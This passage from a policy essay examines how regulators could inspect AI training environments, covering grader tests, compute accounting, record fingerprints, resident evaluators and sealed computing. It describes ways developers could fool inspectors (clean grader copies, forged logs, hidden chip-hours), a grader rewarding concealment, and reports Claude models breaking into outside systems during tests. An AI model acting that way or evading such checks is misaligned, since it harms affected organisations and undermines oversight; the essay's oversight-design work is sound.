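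The chemical regime is the best model for drafting a list because it covers items that look alike and have uses throughout industry, and it uses broad families, output ranges and limits on access to deal with them. The nuclear regime is a good model for declaring research projects, but its intrusive inspections depended on the industry being isolated. The encryption and intrusion-software rules cover the items most similar to training environments. For both, governments settled on short reports and broad exceptions, which is roughly what the theory would predict for software that is widely used and hard to tell apart.

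Vaynman and Volpe expect the same two problems to block international controls on military AI. Their argument applies less strongly to a national rule, because it depends on states' fear of being inspected by rivals. A company may fear leaks from its own government's inspectors, but it cannot refuse to join the regime.

Their history of rockets also suggests that the first problem can become less serious. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets had different designs, and missiles sat in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. A regulator could try to create a similar difference by requiring developers to store training environments separately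 from tests and log every training run that uses the environments. Unlike a silo, a separate store would be very easy to fake, so the rule would mostly help with developers who meant to comply.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. For training environments, the duty to declare would then apply to training a model in a listed environment, and people would remain free to own, write or share these environments. Vaynman and Volpe warn that states can respond to bad behaviour only after it happens. Requiring a declaration before a large training run would partly avoid this problem.

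### Free environments

If a public-domain exemption removed published environments from the count, the developer with 1,000 environments could avoid the duty by publishing most of them. Each environment accounts for 10^22 operations, so to get below an aggregate limit of 10^23, the developer would have to publish 991 and keep nine private. It would give up some trade secrets, but many of its coding tasks probably came from public repositories, and it would lose little by releasing those. It would most likely keep private the expensive simulations it had bought under exclusive contracts, and if there were only nine of those, it would not have to declare any of them to the regulator.

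An exemption for published environments might help by encouraging publication, since outside researchers could then look for flawed graders. But rivals could also use those environments for training, and the regulator would still not know who had trained on them.

Volunteers would be worse off with no exemption. Someone who posts a simulated inbox on a public hub cannot know whether a laboratory in another country will train an agent in it. Requiring people to report environments before publishing them would also revive the dispute over whether source code is speech.

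It would be better to exempt writing, publishing and downloading environments, but count the compute developers use to train in them. A student who downloads 5,000 free tasks and never trains a model would have nothing to declare. A university group training a 10-billion-parameter model on 3,900 coding tasks would use about 10^22 operations, assuming 64 attempts per task of 500,000 tokens each. That is a hundredth of the aggregate limit of 10^24 suggested above, so ordinary academic work would mostly stay outside the rule.

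A large developer could declare a public environment by giving its web address and version, because officials could download the original and read the grader. The developer would still have to give the fuller description of any private changes, since replacing the grader in a free copy of LedgerRoom could turn a bookkeeping exercise into training for something else.

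## How an inspector could check a declaration of training environments

If a developer has filed the LedgerRoom entry, with its limit of 400 actions and its grader that rewards correct final books, an inspector can ask for the environment's files and check them against the entry. Finding environments that the developer did not declare is harder, and most proposals for AI inspection approach that problem by counting computing time.

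### Checking what the developer declared

An inspector would probably start with the grader, then read a sample of the tasks and the instructions for the language model that writes new ones. The settings of each training run also matter because they show which environments the run used and how often.

The inspector should run the grader as well as read its code, because the code may call other programs or use a second model to judge the work, and reading can miss a lot of this. Suppose an engineer has added a line that gives extra points when a simulated manager raises no questions. The inspector submits the same correct books twice, once after the manager has queried an invoice and once after the manager has said nothing. If the second attempt scores higher, the grader rewards more than correct books and the entry in the declaration is wrong. The test takes minutes, but the inspector must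 first think to check whether the manager's silence affects the score.

A developer could prepare a clean copy of the grader for the visit. To catch this, the inspector can take old attempts from the training log, run them through the grader and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. The developer might forge the log too, so the inspector could also re-run a short stretch of training and compare the result with the saved weights, much as Shavit proposes. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data written to fool such partial re-runs is an open problem.

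The developer with 1,000 environments produces 36,500 versions a year, so the inspector has to check a sample. If 1 percent of the versions differ from their descriptions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At four hours per version, checking that sample would take one person about seven months. The sample would usually miss a rare edit. If the line about the manager stays in a single environment all year, the chance of sampling a version that contains it is only about 26 percent.

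Sampling training time would be better than sampling files. The inspector picks random moments in the year and asks which attempts the model was learning from and which environments those attempts came from. Heavily used environments come up more often, and the inspector may also find an environment that is in the training log but missing from the declaration.

Language models can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them after an AI agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case. Anthropic discovered this set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

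Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work. The scan found the same four cases, and no others were as serious.

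This is good evidence that a developer can search its records for something with a clear signature. A grader that rewards concealment leaves no such signature, and an outside inspector would hesitate to rely on the developer's own model. The incidents also show why an inspector should run an environment and not just read its description. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An inspector who only read the description would have approved a false statement that Anthropic apparently believed.

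### Inspectors and their pay

Few people understand large training runs well enough to notice when something is odd. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW limits its staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result.

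A team of 20 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.05 percent of the $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on research and development computing in 2026, so a fee on large developers could easily cover it. Persuading a government to pay inspectors several times what it pays its other officials would be harder.

Some inspectors need not be engineers. An accountant is better placed than an engineer to judge whether LedgerRoom rewards honest bookkeeping, and a nurse would notice if a simulated hospital rewarded unsafe shortcuts. Engineers are likely to be difficult to keep, because a developer could hire an inspector who has just read its rivals' graders. Banning inspectors from taking such jobs for a year or two would protect the rivals but make inspection work less attractive to the people most needed.

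### Counting chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, but if a developer copies a training environment such as LedgerRoom to an undeclared server and trains a model there, no files will be missing from the ones it declared.

Training uses chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation.

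Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for a year, which gives 876 million chip-hours. Its records explain 98 percent of them. The other 2 percent, or 17.5 million chip-hours, might be restarts, faulty chips or metering errors. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the unexplained time is worth:

17.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

That much compute is enough for a large undeclared run. It is 2.5 times the EU's notification threshold and 25 times the aggregate limit of 10^24 suggested earlier for training environments. Using all its chips at once, the developer could finish the run in a little over a week.

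The table shows how much training could fit within smaller errors. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 2.6 × 10^19 operations per coding task, which assumed a 100-billion-parameter model.

| Unexplained share | Chip-hours | Operations | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.5 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | Almost 1 million |
| 0.5% | 4.4 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 876,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | About 49,000 |
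| 0.01% | 87,600 | 1.3 × 10^23 | About 4,900 |

An inspector could rule out an undeclared run of 10^24 operations only if the developer accounted for all but about 0.08 percent of its chip time. This check could not rule out a run at the lower limit of 10^22 operations for families of special concern, because a single chip could do that much work in less than ten months.

Better logging would shrink the unexplained share and show where the missing hours were. If 2,000 chips have no records for the whole year, an inspector can ask about those chips. A gap of 29 minutes a day on every chip adds up to the same total but looks like ordinary maintenance. More precise meters on individual chips would help less than one might expect, because independent errors mostly cancel out across 100,000 chips. A 2 percent error in the total more likely comes from a shared cause, such as a rule that counts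 too much time as idle.

More frequent accounts would also help, since an annual one might reveal a week-long run many months after it finished. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. With weekly accounts, a 2 percent error would allow only about 5 × 10^23 undeclared operations each week. A developer could still hide a little training every week, much as a thief could take a little plutonium every month.

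Somebody would also have to decide how much unexplained chip time to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. A limit of 0.1 percent on unexplained chip time would be the same kind of judgement, though engineers could at least say what it would cost to achieve.

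A developer could also hide training inside declared work by claiming that a job needed 100 million chip-hours when it needed only 90 million. The other 10 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations of undeclared training. To catch this, inspectors would need to estimate how efficiently the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

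Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This is one of their more promising ideas, but it works less well for agentic training than for the large initial training runs it is meant to stop, because a model's attempts at a task are much the same kind of work as answering questions. One group of 128 chips could also do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year at the speed assumed here, enough to exceed the suggested aggregate limit on its own.

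Even a perfect account of chip time would not show what the developer trained. Inspectors can use the total to work out how much undeclared training could have happened, but they still need the logs, the graders and the people who wrote the graders to check the training that did happen.

### When the files have gone

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. A developer with 1,000 environments of 1 gigabyte each could send them all over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 14 minutes, and deleting them might take even less time.

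A challenge inspection could still find some evidence. The chips would still be there, and vendors, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would have their own bills and records. Backups might survive because nobody remembered to delete them. Inspectors could also test whether the trained model outputs the names of LedgerRoom's imaginary suppliers. This evidence would be useful but rather weak, since the names could have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data and a careful developer could change them before training.

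A duty to preserve records would make the inspectors' job easier. Each week the developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of every environment version and of the training log, but keep the files itself. If an inspector later asked for a version, the developer would have to produce files that matched the fingerprint, and so could not quietly substitute a cleaner grader. Storage would be cheap, since the 36,500 versions would fill less than 40 terabytes at 1 gigabyte each, and the text of the attempts behind 10^25 operations would add perhaps 50 terabytes if the model had 100 billion parameters.

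Fingerprints do not help with environments that the developer never records. But the law could make it an offence to train without a record, so inspectors who found unexplained chip time would not have to prove what the developer had used it for. The rule would need to allow for honest failures. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a report by The Next Web, describes a lapse in safeguards that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. A large company can evidently run a system for months in a way that differs from its own description.

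Employees can provide some of the information missing from the files. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their accounts of which tasks the model was trained on, or rely on whistleblowers to come forward.

Both methods work better when more people know about a violation. If 50 employees know about an undeclared project and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 64 percent. With five employees, it is about 10 percent. These figures are invented, and real employees influence one another, but the example suggests a problem for training environments in particular. As language models take over writing tasks and graders, fewer people need to know what is in them.

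Resident inspectors would not have to wait for a report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because a missile could leave only in a large vehicle. A resident inspector at an AI developer would have to watch training jobs and code changes, so having an account on the company's systems would be more useful than being stationed at the gate.

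Anthropic has voluntarily begun to admit outside evaluators. According to *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, the company announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. They also got company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every leading developer admit such evaluators and let them assess its "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

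SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last problem is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor in this way. A law could fix it by giving resident inspectors their own right of access, and could also set conflict-of-interest rules like those for auditors. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder.

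### How much inspectors would learn

Giving an inspector more access increases the harm to the developer if the information leaks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it gives the other side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

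They set out the argument as a bargaining model between a state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If the monitoring state relies only on its own intelligence, an agreement is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is the state's gain from the new weapons, compared with what it would get under punishment. λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapons, and k is the cost of that work. On the left, S is the value the agreement creates, which cheating puts at risk, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. δ discounts the future.

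For example, let G be 50, S be 10, λ be 0.1 and k be 1, with δ close to 1. The temptation is then 4, and the agreement can hold only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If spies and satellites provide a chance of one in ten, the two states need inspections to raise it. But inspectors may learn where the host's defences are weak. If that knowledge would help the monitoring state enough in a conflict, that state may break the agreement to exploit the weaknesses, so the host will refuse the inspections.

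Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had nothing left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

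Training environments are hard to inspect. Outsiders can see a large data centre's buildings and power lines, much as they can see a warship, but they cannot see a grader. An inspector who reads the grader learns what the developer wants its next model to do, and tasks that the current model solves only 20 to 80 percent of the time show what it cannot yet do reliably. The parts of an environment that best confirm a declaration are also the most valuable trade secrets.

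A company cannot refuse national inspection the way a state can refuse to join a treaty, but it would still have good reason to share as little as possible, especially if inspectors might later work for a competitor.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can learn more by reading withheld material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published with passages removed. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

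The October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions but could not look for evidence it had left out. An inspector who only reads a declaration has the same limitation.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received internal training measurements and scores for unreleased models, and could interview researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

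Anthropic had a real secret to protect, since a description of how it speeds up research could help rivals do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but Brinsa notes that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A regulator could similarly let inspectors read every grader while publishing only whether the declaration was accurate. For that to be credible, the public would have to trust the inspectors, and the developer should not choose them or decide which requests to refuse.

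Managed access can limit what inspectors learn. A developer could keep the files on its own computers, hide customer records, and show the scoring rules for only 300 tasks chosen by the inspector. These measures would protect most of the files, but the inspector would still remember a clever idea they had seen.

Secure computing could go further, because some chips have a sealed area in which only a program approved by both sides can run, and neither side can see the other's data. The developer could load LedgerRoom's files into a machine with such a chip, and the inspector's program could count the tasks, find the longest unsupervised stretch and test whether the manager's questions affect the score. It would report only those results. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. A company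 would be less able to defeat the chips' security, so a national regulator checking one could probably start sooner.

The sealed machine has to receive the right files, which is another reason for the weekly fingerprints. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with hiring or electricity data. Daley therefore wants inspection systems to have "filterability", meaning that the developer can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley points out that this falls well short of protecting a whole regime against a hostile state.

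A sealed program can also run only the checks that somebody wrote into it. It would catch the line about the manager only if an inspector had already thought to test for it. A person reading the grader might notice the line without looking for it, so a regulator would probably want to use the sealed program for most of the files and send a few people to read the rest.
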